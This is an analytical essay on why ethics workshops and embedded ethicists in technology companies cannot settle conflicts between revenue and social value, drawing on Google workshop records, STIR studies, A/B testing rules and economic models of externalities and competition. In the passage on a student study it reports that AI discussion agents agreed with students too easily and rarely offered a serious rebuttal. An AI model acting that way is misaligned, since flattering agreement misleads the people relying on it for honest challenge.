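# The limits of team-level responsible innovation: why conflicts between commercial and social value need governance beyond workshops

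## What does responsible innovation ask of product teams, and where is it said to stop?

Responsible innovation means anticipating the social effects of a new technology, involving the people it will affect, and changing course in response. *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013) describes four dimensions of it: anticipation, inclusion, reflexivity and responsiveness.

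For a team building a short-video feed, for example, anticipation means asking early what the feed might do to people, including effects nobody on the team intends, such as teenagers sleeping less. Inclusion means asking teenagers and their parents that question instead of guessing their answers. Reflexivity means examining the team's own assumptions, such as the belief that a feed is better if people watch it longer. Responsiveness means acting on the answers by changing the design, delaying the launch or not launching.

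A team can anticipate, consult and reflect without anyone's permission, but responsiveness is more demanding because it can mean changing or dropping a product. For that, the team needs a decision right (the recognised authority to approve, delay or stop a product) or the agreement of someone who holds one.

This was less of a difficulty where the idea began. Stilgoe and his co-authors developed their framework partly alongside a research project on geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) funded by the UK Research Councils, and a public funder can attach conditions to a grant or withhold it. The European Union likewise promoted "responsible research and innovation" as a way to get more social value out of publicly funded research. But Gurzawska, Mäkinen and Brey (2017) pointed out that businesses accounted for 64% of research and development spending in the EU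 in 2015, and that companies did not recognise the concept that policymakers and academics were applying. When the idea did move into companies, the body paying for a project also expected to profit from it.

### How a technology company decides what to build

*Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2023) describes companies like Google as networks of largely autonomous teams. Each team chooses and frames a problem, develops a solution, and only then takes a recommendation to senior managers or executives. Google also has review boards that check projects against its AI principles and its privacy and security standards, but they mostly get involved after the team has settled much of the design.

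In the meantime, two kinds of document guide the team's work. A product requirements document (PRD) describes what the team will build, for whom, and how the team will judge success. Objectives and key results (OKRs) are the team's targets for a period, often a quarter. Each objective is stated in words, such as "make the feed more engaging", and paired with a few numbers that count as reaching it, such as a 2% rise in daily viewing time.

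Whether a change then reaches the public often depends on an A/B test. The company shows the existing version to one randomly chosen group of users and the new version to another, and compares what the two groups do. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) explains how Spotify uses this comparison to recommend whether to ship the change. Success metrics are the numbers the team wants to raise. Guardrail metrics are numbers that must not fall by more than an agreed margin. Spotify also watches for any important metric getting worse and checks that the experiment ran properly. In the paper's example, a team wants people to play more minutes of music. It uses minutes of podcasts as the guardrail, so that music does not grow at the expense of podcasts, and also monitors the share of users whose app crashes.

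Let δ be the true average difference that the change makes to a metric, with higher values better, and let ε be the loss the company will tolerate on a guardrail metric. Under the rule, the change passes if the test gives good evidence that δ > 0 for at least one success metric and that δ > −ε for every guardrail metric, provided that no watched metric has got worse and the experiment was sound.

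This arithmetic does not inherently favour revenue. A company could make teenagers' sleep a guardrail, and the rule would then block a feature that reduced it too much. But the rule cannot account for a harm that nobody measures, so it matters a good deal who picks the metrics. Schultzberg and his co-authors note that a company can make certain metrics compulsory for every experiment while letting the team choose its measure of success.

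In practice, the most important measure tends to be commercial. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest rule for acting on A/B tests at Netflix, which is to launch the version with the largest effect on a "north star" metric, such as long-term subscriber retention or revenue. The paper evaluates decision rules by the same standard. Using 123 past tests, it estimates that a new rule would have raised the cumulative gain in the north star metric by 33%, and Netflix adopted that rule. Netflix runs thousands of A/B tests a year, so executives can hardly deliberate over each change and exert influence mostly by choosing the metric and the rule.

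AI has begun to take over some of the product team's work. *AgentX* (2026), a technical report on a system at the Chinese video app Kuaishou, describes AI agents that propose changes to the recommendation feed, write the code and judge the A/B tests. In three weeks the agents turned 374 ideas into 10 changes fit for launch, with gains of 0.561% in the time users spent in the app and more than 100 million yuan in annualised revenue. Human reviewers still approve, revise, defer or reject the shortlisted ideas before any coding starts, and a bad result on a guardrail metric can block a launch. But engineers in such a system less often have to stop and think about what a change is for, and the results depend more on the objective that people set at the start.

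### A value conflict, and two things that resemble one

A value conflict here means a choice in which the option that earns the company the most is worse for users or the public than another available option. Suppose the short-video team has tested two versions of its feed. Version A plays one video after another without end, while version B pauses after an hour and asks whether the viewer wants to continue. The company earns more from version A because people watch longer and see more advertisements. But version B is better for users, who sleep more with it and say they prefer it when asked.

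If the team had never thought about sleep but would willingly have built version B once someone mentioned it, the problem would have been an oversight, which better reflection can fix. The conflict might also be only apparent. Viewing time is a proxy, a quick measure that stands in for a long-term goal, and Chou and colleagues warn that a change may raise a proxy without raising the goal, even when the two are strongly correlated. Version B's better-rested users might still be using the app a year later, while the others have deleted it. In that case B would be the more profitable version, and a team with patience and good data could have shown it.

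Some disputes between ethics and revenue will be resolved in one of these ways, but nobody knows in advance how many. People can also disagree about what is better for users, which the example assumes is settled. The argument about the limits of team-level work concerns the cases that remain after the team has noticed the harm, measured it properly, and found that the better version costs money.

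### The claim

People who run ethics workshops state that limit most plainly. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026, *Journal of Responsible Innovation*) draws on more than 70 moral imagination workshops that its authors and their colleagues held at Google between 2019 and 2025, with about 1,000 participants. In these one- to two-day sessions, a team plays through a future scenario, deliberates on the values at stake and writes commitments. The paper mainly examines why engineers take some ethics work seriously and dismiss other work. It attributes the difference to "epistemic trust", the degree to which engineers regard the exercise, its content and the people who lead it as credible.

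The paper also discusses the limits of trust. Facilitators work for the same employer as the participants, and the teams most resistant to ethics may never sign up. Commitments can also shrink into deliverables that fit comfortably into existing plans. In addition, the paper describes "structural conflicts between commercial imperatives and social values" that need governance mechanisms outside the scope of any workshop. It concludes that building trust at team level is "necessary" but not "sufficient" for responsible innovation.

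Three of the seven authors were employees of Google or Google DeepMind when the paper came out, and held stock in the parent company, Alphabet, as part of their pay. Another three did the work while at Google, and Benjamin Lange, a philosopher at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, did part of the research as a visiting scientist there. People who have spent years on a programme have reason to think it necessary, and the authors say that they cannot rule out self-serving bias. Their admission that the programme is insufficient deserves more weight, because they have much less reason to make it.

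They say that governance must settle these conflicts, but not whether that means a board with a veto, a regulator, a different form of ownership or something else. The group's earlier work does not answer this either. In 2023 Lange and colleagues made almost the same argument about formal controls, calling codes of conduct, training and review boards "necessary but insufficient" because they did not reach the norms of engineering teams. Together, the two papers present formal controls and team-level work as complements, but leave open what happens when a team with excellent norms recommends the less profitable version.

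Von Schomberg and Blok's (2020) editorial, *Responsible Innovation (RI) in the midst of an innovation crisis*, reaches a similar conclusion by another route. It asserts that the social purpose of responsible innovation "fundamentally conflicts" with the drive to maximise economic growth. It cites research by Deniz Frost, Kathrin Braun and Cordula Kropp, who ran reflection exercises with people developing new technology and found an underlying assumption that, among their aims, marketability was "the precondition for all others". This thesis is broader than the one from Google because it places the conflict in the idea of innovation itself. The Google thesis requires only that there are some conflicts a workshop cannot resolve.

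Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, describes participatory design in nearly the same words, as "necessary but not sufficient", but for a reason that has little to do with money. A developer may know that a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it but see only a technical trade-off, while a manager who knows how vulnerable the users are may never hear about the delay. If the developer does raise a concern, colleagues may discount it as outside a developer's competence. Gogoll therefore argues that ethical failure can persist even when everyone means well and no incentives clash. The two explanations call for different remedies. For Gogoll, no single measure is enough, whether ethics training, a review board or a reporting channel. A company has to help developers recognise the ethical side of what they know, give their concerns a fair hearing even outside their speciality,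 and bring the scattered knowledge together, all at the same time. In a value conflict, decision-makers already have the relevant knowledge, but the company still has to choose between the better product and the more profitable one.

### What would show the claim to be right or wrong

"Necessary" and "not sufficient" are separate assertions, and either could be true without the other.

Read strictly, "necessary" means that no company innovates responsibly unless its product teams take ethics work seriously. A single company whose engineers found ethics work tiresome, but who built a safer product because a law or a large customer required it, would refute this. A milder reading is that, under the same rules, teams that trust ethics work do better than teams that do not. This is more plausible but harder to test. Someone, preferably not the facilitators, would have to compare what similar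 teams later built with and without the workshops.

The workshop records do not allow that comparison. All the participants were volunteers, and Lange and colleagues did not formally evaluate outcomes and describe their findings as practitioners' hypotheses. The records bear on a narrower claim, that engineers who distrust a workshop disengage from it. A workshop may well need trust to succeed, but that does not show that responsible innovation depends on workshops or on any other effort that requires this kind of trust.

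"Not sufficient" is easier to establish, since in strict logic a single failure is enough. But the record would need to show that a team recognised a harm, agreed on a better and less profitable alternative, and asked for it, and that the company chose otherwise. Without evidence that the team recognised the harm, the case may only show poor reflection. If the warning never reached the people who decide, the case supports Gogoll's account instead. Calling such conflicts structural adds the claim that the same thing happens across companies and under managers of quite different character, so that replacing one manager would not help. The opposing evidence would be companies that have repeatedly given up substantial revenue because of team deliberation alone, with no law, public scandal or unusual ownership influencing the decision.

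The claim also implies that governance can supply what workshops lack, but the failure of workshops is not evidence that it can. A review board could be just as powerless against a revenue target, and an audit could produce paperwork without changing the product. Each mechanism needs to be tested separately, by comparing what companies build under it with what similar companies build without it, or with what the same companies built before.

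## What do ethics workshops and embedded ethicists change?

Team-level work can have four kinds of effect. Engineers may notice ethical issues they used to miss, reason about those issues better, and design the product differently, and users or the public may be better off as a result. An early effect does not guarantee a later one. The short-video team could notice that its feed keeps teenagers awake at night, discuss the problem well, and launch the feed unchanged. So when a study reports success, it matters which of these effects it measured.

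### Inside a moral imagination workshop

Moral imagination workshops at Google are voluntary and happen at the request of a team lead, product manager or other team member. Lange and colleagues designed them this way because they expect engineers to resist ethics work imposed on them. But the rest of the team may not share the enthusiasm of the person who asked, and some participants still arrive feeling that their work is under attack.

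The facilitators first talk to whoever signed the team up to learn what the team is building and how its members get on, and to agree on the workshop's purpose. They use the answers to write a "technomoral scenario", a story set in a future where the ethical consequences of the team's technology have become hard to ignore. In interviews about the programme, this tailoring stood out as the biggest factor in a workshop's success. The facilitators also recommend groups of 8 to 16, because participation was sometimes poorer, and commitments more superficial, in groups of 20 or more.

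The workshop starts with what the team already believes about the good its product does and the values it serves. A scenario then challenges those beliefs. In the version Lange and colleagues described in 2023, the story extends the product's logic 5 or 10 years ahead and ends on a cliffhanger. Participants play users, regulators, affected communities or people who want to abuse the system, and argue against each other in those roles. For the short-video team, the story might be set in 2036, when schools open at noon because so few pupils have slept. An engineer playing a headteacher might have to argue against a colleague playing an advertiser.

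Other exercises further broaden what the team considers. One uses the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people judge an arrangement without knowing what position they will hold in it. In another, facilitators show the team a list of types of harm and ask how its product could cause them and what the team could build instead.

Participants then deliberate together. The facilitators ask which values are at stake, whose interests the product affects, what the team is responsible for and what it is unsure about. They offer concepts such as fairness and autonomy to help engineers express intuitions that are hard to put in technical language. They avoid words like "deontology", which put people off in the early workshops. The team then uses these concepts to try to agree on how to resolve a particular conflict between values.

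At the end, the team writes "Responsibility Objectives". Each objective commits the team to a specific investigation, design change or review, and is written to fit into its OKRs or product requirements document. The short-video team could promise that by the end of the quarter it will test how endless play affects teenagers' sleep, or go further and make sleep a guardrail metric. The facilitators also encourage teams to ask whether they are solving the right problem and whether they should abandon some of their aims.

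### What the Google records show

Lange observed 10 of the 70 or more workshops and interviewed facilitators and some of the participants. The researchers selected a varied set of well-documented workshops and looked for telling incidents, such as the team taking up an ethical point or someone passing responsibility to another department. They then checked the remaining workshops for the same patterns. They identified 24 "failure modes", or ways a workshop can lose the engineers' trust, and developed nine design principles for avoiding them.

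Many workshop failures are unrelated to money. In one workshop, the lead facilitator got a technical fact about the team's system wrong, and several engineers visibly withdrew. A colleague with more technical knowledge admitted the mistake and explained why the ethical point still held, and the team rejoined the discussion.

Some of the incidents suggest better reasoning. In one session, a senior manager presented ethical considerations as justifications for decisions he had already made, and the junior engineers kept quiet. The facilitators had everyone write down their answers before speaking and invited the juniors by name to contribute. By the afternoon, the juniors were raising concerns that challenged what the manager had said. Another team found the exercises so remote from its work that the facilitators dropped the agenda and asked what was worrying it most. This revealed that the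 team had been avoiding a conflict between fairness and the need to scale up its system. The team wrote new Responsibility Objectives for its next development cycle, though Lange and colleagues do not report what happened to the system.

When teams wrote objectives from a workshop into OKRs or requirements documents, the researchers found signs that the issues kept coming up in later project discussions. Workshops that ended in general discussion usually left few such signs. Writing the objectives down may well help a team remember them, but a team that already cared about the issues would also be more likely to write them down. Even if the issues keep coming up, the team may not change the product.

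The facilitators followed up when they could to check whether teams had carried out their objectives, but not systematically, so nobody can say what share of the commitments led to a design change. In 2023 Lange and colleagues announced research to measure how well the programme changed ethical culture, but the 2026 paper reports no results from it, which is a serious gap after six years of workshops.

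### An ethicist in the laboratory

Socio-technical integration research (STIR) takes longer than a workshop and stays closer to daily work. An embedded ethicist, who is a humanist or social scientist, works beside a group of engineers, traditionally for 12 weeks, and meets with them regularly to question their decisions as they make them. Erik Fisher, who developed the approach, aimed it at the "midstream" of research, after a funder has approved a project and before anyone uses the results.

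The ethicist and the researcher follow a short protocol in which they pick a decision and identify the opportunity behind it, the relevant considerations, the alternatives and the likely outcomes. Schuurbiers (2011), in *What happens in the Lab*, describes such conversations with doctoral students in molecular biology at Delft University of Technology and Arizona State University. One student in Delft could put either a human gene or a mouse gene into a microbe. He had discussed the technical side with his supervisors, but not whether using a human gene was morally acceptable. He told Schuurbiers that the mouse gene felt "safer" to him, partly because human DNA still came from a person. They also discussed public attitudes to genetic modification and different kinds of ethical reasoning. The student had already decided on the mouse gene, but in the conversation he voiced and examined a moral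 reason he already had.

STIR distinguishes three stages in such conversations. A "de facto modulation" is an existing influence on a decision, whether or not the researcher has noticed it. A "reflexive modulation" occurs when the researcher notices the influence and thinks about it, and a "deliberate modulation" occurs when the researcher acts on that awareness. Deliberate modulations come closest to design changes, but they can be as small as consulting a colleague.

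Schuurbiers worked closely with four students and interviewed another four only at the start and the end, as controls. This is a better design than most in the field, but his paper does not report whether the two groups had diverged by the end. The most visible change in behaviour concerned safety. Some researchers opened cupboards while still wearing the gloves that protected them from acrylamide, a toxic chemical. Schuurbiers pointed this out at a group meeting, which led to a heated debate about safety rules. A few days later several members of the group had started wearing their lab coats again. The rules alone had not been enough to make them do this. But the coats protected their wearers and cost nobody any money, so this was not a value conflict.

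### Embedded ethicists in companies

*Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry* (Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer, 2012) reports a trial of the method at DSM, a Dutch company with more than 22,000 employees. Flipse spent 12 weeks with five researchers who were developing a microbe to make a product from renewable materials instead of petrochemicals. The standard protocol covered the technical and social aspects of decisions, and Flipse's team added economic aspects for use in a company.

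The authors judged that awareness rose in all five participants. In October the lead geneticist could not think of any ethical or social issue he had faced in the past year. In January he readily brought up the project's environmental purpose and objections to genetic modification. Four of the five initially regarded the conversations as an addition to their work, but by the end all of them saw a place for such reflection in the job.

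The study had no comparison group, and Flipse both held the conversations and helped to judge their effect. Flipse and his co-authors concede that participants may have learned to say what he wanted to hear. They reply that some participants also acted differently, which is reasonable, but it means the evidence for an effect depends on what those participants did.

They describe the geneticist's case most fully. DSM's business department had stopped him from presenting his results at a conference. He thought the scientific community should hear about them, and that both he and the company would gain from the exchange. Some weeks later he had permission to speak, and he now explained the talk as a way to convince the market that DSM's process was greener than one based on another organism. Flipse had also discussed the matter with the executives in the meantime, so the new argument may not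 be the only reason he got permission.

Other participants took similar steps. One organised a symposium on communicating scientific results, including those on sustainability, and another set out to gather information to persuade managers to use a particular machine. These researchers became better at connecting social concerns to the company's interests. No one in any of the study's examples gave up a more profitable design for a less harmful one, so the study does not show whether an embedded ethicist would make that choice more likely.

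In *Responsible innovation during front-end development*, Flipse and van de Loo (2018) tested a shorter version with three project leaders in the Dutch process industry who were planning engineering projects that cost between about €300,000 and €100 million. Over five weeks, van de Loo held two interviews and up to three protocol sessions with each leader. To get to the important issues quickly, he used a checklist of 47 things that can complicate a project, from contracts and technical uncertainty to political influence.

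One leader was planning work on a pipe behind a single valve and assumed the valve would not leak. Van de Loo kept returning to this assumption. The leader raised it with his team and then with the company's expert, who considered the risk low. At the last session, he still intended to ask whether the valve was worth testing in advance. Flipse and van de Loo counted nine such sequences for him, each going from an existing influence to reflection to action, and four for the second leader. The third project stalled because the client no longer planned to go ahead.

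Most of the actions involved starting a conversation with a colleague or an expert. These conversations may well lead to a safer project, but the study did not follow the projects long enough to find out. The checklist also covers ordinary project risks as well as social ones, so the nine sequences did not necessarily all lead to ethical decisions. The second leader said he could not attribute his decisions solely to the sessions, and the authors agree that they cannot separate the outsider's effect from that of the leaders' own experience and their talks with colleagues.

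### How much awareness can an hour of discussion add?

The largest measured gains come from a study of students. In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) adapted Judgment Call, a workshop game for industry product teams. Players identify the people a technology might affect, write reviews of it from those people's points of view, pick out the main problems and propose solutions. Forty-five science and engineering undergraduates, in groups of three, discussed a smart lens with a miniature camera that augments the wearer's memory.

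Three AI agents joined every group. One emphasised care for people whom others might overlook, one stressed duties and worst cases, and one looked for practical solutions. A fourth agent moderated. Before and after the session, the students rated themselves on statements such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions".

Seo and colleagues report gains of 1.43 in awareness of ethical issues and 1.28 in reasoning about consequences. These figures are Cohen's *d*, the average change divided by a standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. By convention, values above 0.8 are large.

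These numbers are impressive, but they are the students' ratings of themselves. Nobody assessed whether their arguments had improved, so even the reasoning score is closer to a measure of confidence. The students also answered the second questionnaire right after a session that was obviously about ethics. Without a control group, the researchers could not separate the effect of their system from novelty or general learning, and they did not check whether the gains lasted.

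The students' interview comments may be more informative for companies. They complained that the AI agents agreed with them too easily and rarely offered a serious rebuttal. Yet they put 59 of their 74 questions to the agents and 15 to each other, partly because questioning a fellow student felt more confrontational. An engineer who wants to delay a launch has to disagree with colleagues and managers, and this kind of practice gave the students little experience of that.

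Weak study designs are common in this field. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners and found only two that ran controlled experiments. The Google records, the STIR studies and the student experiment are decent evidence that structured conversations make people more aware of ethical issues, at least for a while. They also contain some signs of better reasoning and a handful of small changes in behaviour, but none of them followed a product to its users.

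### When the workshop meets a deadline

Several of the failure modes in the Google workshops involve commercial pressure. One is "temporal discounting", in which participants put immediate deadlines ahead of long-term ethical consequences. It occurred in teams that were short of resources or approaching a major launch. These teams tended to postpone taking part when it mattered most, unless a member pointed out the consequences of an ethical failure.

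Lange and colleagues recommend linking the discussion to the team's current work and presenting it as a way to reduce risk. This should persuade a team whose product might otherwise lead to a lawsuit or an embarrassing recall. It is much less persuasive for external harms, which fall on others and cost the company nothing. For example, if a product makes teenagers lose sleep but increases the company's revenue, the team has no commercial risk to reduce.

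A team may also engage with an ethical problem and then hand it to someone else. The facilitators call this "responsibility deflection", and their notes record remarks such as "legal would need to weigh in". The facilitators respond by treating participants as responsible for the work and steering them back to what they can influence. This is sensible when an engineer is avoiding a decision that belongs to the team. But an engineer who calls something "a policy decision" may be right that the company assigns it to someone else, and feeling more responsible will not give the team the authority to make it.

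Facilitators can also seem naive about the pressures that engineers face from their superiors, the market and conflicting goals within the company. Experienced teams with little time or money were especially likely to see them this way. Facilitators can address this by acknowledging the constraints openly and presenting challenges as a joint inquiry. One facilitator described the aim as "earning the right to push back". But a facilitator who knows the team well enough to be credible may also come to accept its assumptions.

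Embedded ethicists have a similar problem. Schuurbiers found that researchers were willing to question the values behind their work once they felt the conversations also helped their research. But he was a guest in the laboratory, and he notes that an embedded ethicist has no "jurisdiction" when people strongly disagree about values. At DSM, Flipse and colleagues needed the goodwill of both management and researchers, and they warn that criticism that goes too far could damage both relationships.

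### Co-optation

Co-optation is the absorption of an ethics effort into the goals it was meant to question. It is hard to prevent because facilitators gain trust partly by showing engineers that ethics can help them achieve their aims. If ethics then becomes merely "good for the product", in the words of Lange and colleagues, facilitators may no longer be able to use it to challenge the product's direction. The facilitators described this as a persistent tension. At worst, the trust they build makes the company's existing objectives look more legitimate.

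Lange and colleagues draw on research about social scientists who worked alongside synthetic biologists in the UK and were often cast as critics or as people who predict the future. An organisation can invite someone in such a role to meetings and listen politely without changing its objectives.

The conference talk at DSM illustrates the difficulty, since the geneticist got his way after he connected his wish to the company's business strategy. Flipse and colleagues suggest linking social and ethical aspects to key performance indicators, the measures a company uses to judge its projects. They add that the method must leave room for critical inquiry if it is to be more than a public relations tool. Translating concerns into business terms probably gets many good ideas adopted that would otherwise fail. But it works only for concerns that have a business case, so the more an ethics programme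 relies on this, the less it can do about value conflicts.

Lange and colleagues try to protect their workshops from co-optation by agreeing on goals openly with the team beforehand, leaving participants in charge of the deliberation, and making room for questions about whether the product should go ahead in its current form. They think voluntary participation also helps, because the team has chosen to reflect and is not just complying with a review. They judge that these measures only partly address co-optation, and that their remedy for temporal discounting is also partial. They have not tested whether any of the nine principles prevents the failures it targets.

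Even a well-written commitment depends on decisions made elsewhere in the company. One team had drafted Responsibility Objectives for a feature for business customers when a corporate restructuring changed the project's scope. The objectives no longer fitted the project and eventually lapsed, though nothing in the account suggests that anyone wanted to get rid of them. The team had also made a presentation and an internal website, which attracted interest from neighbouring teams and kept people talking about the ethics of that product area.

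## Why can a team that reasons well still be unable to act on its judgement?

Suppose the short-video team has done everything that could be expected of it in a workshop. It has noticed that its endless feed reduces teenagers' sleep, measured the effect, and agreed that the feed should pause after an hour. Whether the company launches the change still depends on what it would cost, who has the authority to accept that cost, and how rival apps respond.

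### Four kinds of conflict

Sometimes the responsible option also pays, as it would if well-rested viewers kept the app for longer, and the conflict is only apparent.

In other cases the responsible option does little commercial harm and the team is allowed to decide for itself. A reminder that appears only after midnight, for example, might lower viewing time by 0.1%, which the team can make up elsewhere before the end of the quarter. Workshops and embedded ethicists are most likely to change a product in these cases, because they work with the people who have the authority to decide.

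A team can't act on its judgement when the responsible option costs more than it may authorise. If a pause after an hour of viewing lowers viewing time by 5%, the team will miss its targets, and the decision passes to an executive. More reflection may improve the team's recommendation, but the executive took no part in the deliberation and has to answer for the revenue.

Finally, rivals may undo one company's restraint. If viewers who reach the pause open another app, they sleep no better and the company loses revenue. Even a chief executive who agrees with the team might then reject the pause, unless something also restrains the rival apps.

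The same proposal can move from one of these situations to another. A pause that a company could easily survive in January may ruin it in June, after a competitor has launched its own endless feed.

### Harm that costs the company nothing

In a well-informed market, a company has selfish reasons to make safe products. Customers pay less for a product they know to be dangerous, and people hurt by it can sue. These reasons disappear when the harm falls on people other than the company and its customers.

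Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) why external harm is likely to be common in AI. Buyers can rarely judge how safe a complex system is, so they cannot pay more for a safer one. The people harmed are often not the buyers. If software that assesses defendants before trial is biased, for example, the defendants suffer more than the court that bought it. Other harms, such as declining trust in online sources, are so diffuse that it may be hard to hold any one company liable. A disaster could cost more than a company or its insurer can pay, and future generations cannot penalise today's companies for harming them.

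Askell and her co-authors expect companies to spend too little on preventing such harms. They mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They call this a kind of worst case and do not find it plausible, since the people who run and work for companies also care about the effects of their products. They warn that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can be self-fulfilling.

### A worked example

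A team and an executive can agree on all the facts and still choose differently. As an invented example, suppose the endless feed earns the company $10 million a year and does $25 million of harm, mostly through lost sleep and its effects on school and work. The pausing feed earns $6 million and does $5 million of harm. If we count only these earnings and harms, the endless feed leaves society $15 million worse off, and the pausing feed leaves it $1 million better off.

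The company bears 4% of the harm, because some tired viewers delete the app or complain. An executive who counts only the company's money therefore makes this comparison:

- endless feed: 10 − 0.04 × 25 = $9 million
- pausing feed: 6 − 0.04 × 5 = $5.8 million

The endless feed wins by $3.2 million.

The team also cares about the harm that other people bear, which is $24 million for the endless feed and $4.8 million for the pausing one. Let w be the weight the team gives to this harm. If w = 0, the team ignores it, and if w = 1, a dollar of harm to a stranger counts as much as a dollar lost by the company. The team prefers the pausing feed when

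5.8 − 4.8w > 9 − 24w,

which simplifies to w > 1/6. This is not a demanding standard. The team only has to care more about six dollars of harm to strangers than about one dollar of company profit.

A workshop might raise the team's w from 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.1 the team would have chosen the endless feed, and at 0.5 it clearly favours the pause. The workshop has succeeded, but an executive whose w is still zero compares $9 million with $5.8 million and launches the endless feed.

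The executive's choice would change if the executive came to care about strangers, or if someone without such concerns took over a company that bore more of the harm. Let s be the share of the harm that the company bears. A company that looks only at its own money prefers the pausing feed when

6 − 5s > 10 − 25s,

or s > 20%. The company does not have to pay for all the damage, because the pause prevents $20 million of harm and costs only $4 million in earnings. A fifth of the harm is enough to tip the balance, though in this example that is five times what the company bears now.

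### Rewarding what can be measured

Executives and engineers who care a good deal about teenagers can also act as though w were zero, because of how the company pays and promotes them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of this problem.

In their model, an employee divides attention among several tasks, and the employer measures the results of each with varying accuracy. Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured results. In the main version, the employee finds effort equally burdensome whichever task it goes to, so only the total matters. A bigger bonus for one task then makes the employee work harder on it and draws attention away from the others. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the less the employer can do to draw attention back to them, and the smaller the bonus for the first should be. Sometimes the best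 contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even when one task can be measured well and the employee would respond strongly to a reward.

Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate this with the American debate about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. The short-video team faces a similar problem if the company rewards viewing time, which it can count every day, but does not measure teenagers' sleep. An engineer who spends a week trying to protect teenagers' sleep has a week less for the quarterly target.

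The model implies that, besides weakening bonuses, an employer can address the problem by restricting what employees may do or by splitting the work into separate jobs. One employee then does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives, while another does the rest under weaker ones. A company could, for example, employ safety staff whose pay does not depend on viewing time. But the work is hard to split when a single design decision determines both how long people watch and how well they sleep, and the company would still have to decide whose judgement prevails. Separate jobs also conflict with the hope behind moral imagination workshops that engineers will treat ethics as part of their own work.

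Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory has another limit, which is that it assumes the employer benefits from all the tasks, just as a school wants its pupils to be curious as well as good at tests. A bonus that ruins one of the tasks is therefore a mistake that the employer has a reason to correct. The same applies to the video company if lost sleep eventually drives viewers away. But where the harm is external, a bonus for viewing time gets the owners what they want. Even if the company measured every teenager's sleep perfectly, the executive in the example would still be choosing between $9 million and $5.8 million.

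### What a rival changes

Suppose now that a competitor launches an endless feed. Some viewers who would have accepted the pause leave for the rival app, which takes $3 million from the pausing feed's earnings. To keep the calculation simple, assume that the company's own endless feed would still earn $10 million. The company now prefers to pause only if

3 − 5s > 10 − 25s,

so the threshold rises from 20% to 35%. The table gives the company's annual profit in millions of dollars, after it has paid its share of the harm.

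| Share of harm the company bears | Endless feed | Pausing feed, if the rival pauses too | Pausing feed, if the rival is endless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 9.00 | 5.80 | 2.80 |
| 20% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| 25% | 3.75 | 4.75 | 1.75 |
| 35% | 1.25 | 4.25 | 1.25 |

If a rule makes both companies pause, the pausing feed recovers its $3 million and the threshold returns to 20%. A company that bears less than 20% still has a reason to break the rule, so the rule needs a penalty, but the penalty can be smaller if the rival complies. At a share of 4%, the company would gain $3.2 million by breaking the rule while its rival complied, compared with $6.2 million if its rival broke it too.

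This helps explain why a company might ask for government regulation of its own products. Askell and colleagues mention Microsoft, which in 2018 called for regulation of facial recognition. They point out that safeguards against misuse may cost a company more than they earn if the company is not liable for the misuse and no law forbids it.

The row for 25% is an example of what they call a collective action problem. If both companies pause, each earns $4.75 million, and if neither does, each earns $3.75 million. Both would therefore like to pause together, but a company that pauses alone is left with $1.75 million. Let p be the probability that the rival will pause. Pausing is the better bet when

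4.75p + 1.75(1 − p) > 3.75,

which means p > 2/3. Two companies that both want to pause may fail to do so because neither is confident enough about the other.

Askell and colleagues derive five conditions that make cooperation more likely in such a situation. A company is more willing to show restraint if it trusts the other to do the same, if it gains more when both show restraint, and if it loses less when it is the only one to do so. It also helps if companies gain less by exploiting a careful rival and lose more when nobody is careful. Companies can influence some of these conditions themselves, for instance by being open about what they are doing.

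At 4%, however, each company earns $9 million if both feeds are endless and $5.80 million if both pause, so they have no common interest in restraint, even if they trust each other. Askell and her co-authors believe that many AI companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society. If they are right, industry agreements could achieve a lot, but if the companies are content with the risks they impose on others, pressure to reduce those risks has to come from outside.

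### Does competition wear down ethics?

AI developers may compete as much on speed as for customers. Askell and colleagues describe a race in which being first brings the largest reward. A developer that cuts back on safety testing moves up in the race, which gives the others a reason to cut back too. This pressure is greatest when the leaders are close together. All the developers may end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with more dangerous systems.

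The argument assumes that companies gain by being first to market, which the paper concedes may be false. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that this advantage is often larger than that of being first. Askell and her co-authors therefore present their analysis as a pessimistic scenario, not a forecast. They also ask why drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early, do not usually race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.

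Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, gives a more general account of how competition spreads conduct that most people condemn. He assumes that business owners value ethical conduct and will pay more for it when they are richer. If one firm cuts its costs by employing children, it can lower its prices. Its competitors then earn less, become less willing to pay for ethical conduct, and begin to employ children as well, even if none of them is greedier than before.

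Corruption is a useful test of this mechanism. Some officials take bribes to reduce a firm's taxes, which lowers its costs, while others demand bribes on top of the normal fee for a permit, which raises its costs. Shleifer argues that competition between firms spreads the cost-cutting bribes, because firms that pay them can undercut honest rivals. Firms that have to pay extra for a permit have a reason to complain to the police. But Shleifer reasons from examples and does not measure how much of the misconduct competition causes.

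His argument applies directly to ethics workshops, which are a form of what he calls moral suasion. He expects persuasion to work better on a company with profits to spare, such as Nike, whose brand lets it charge more, and to fail with firms struggling to survive. He doubts that regulation will do much better where the state is weak. He is more hopeful about the long run, because competition makes societies richer, and richer societies are willing to pay more for ethical behaviour.

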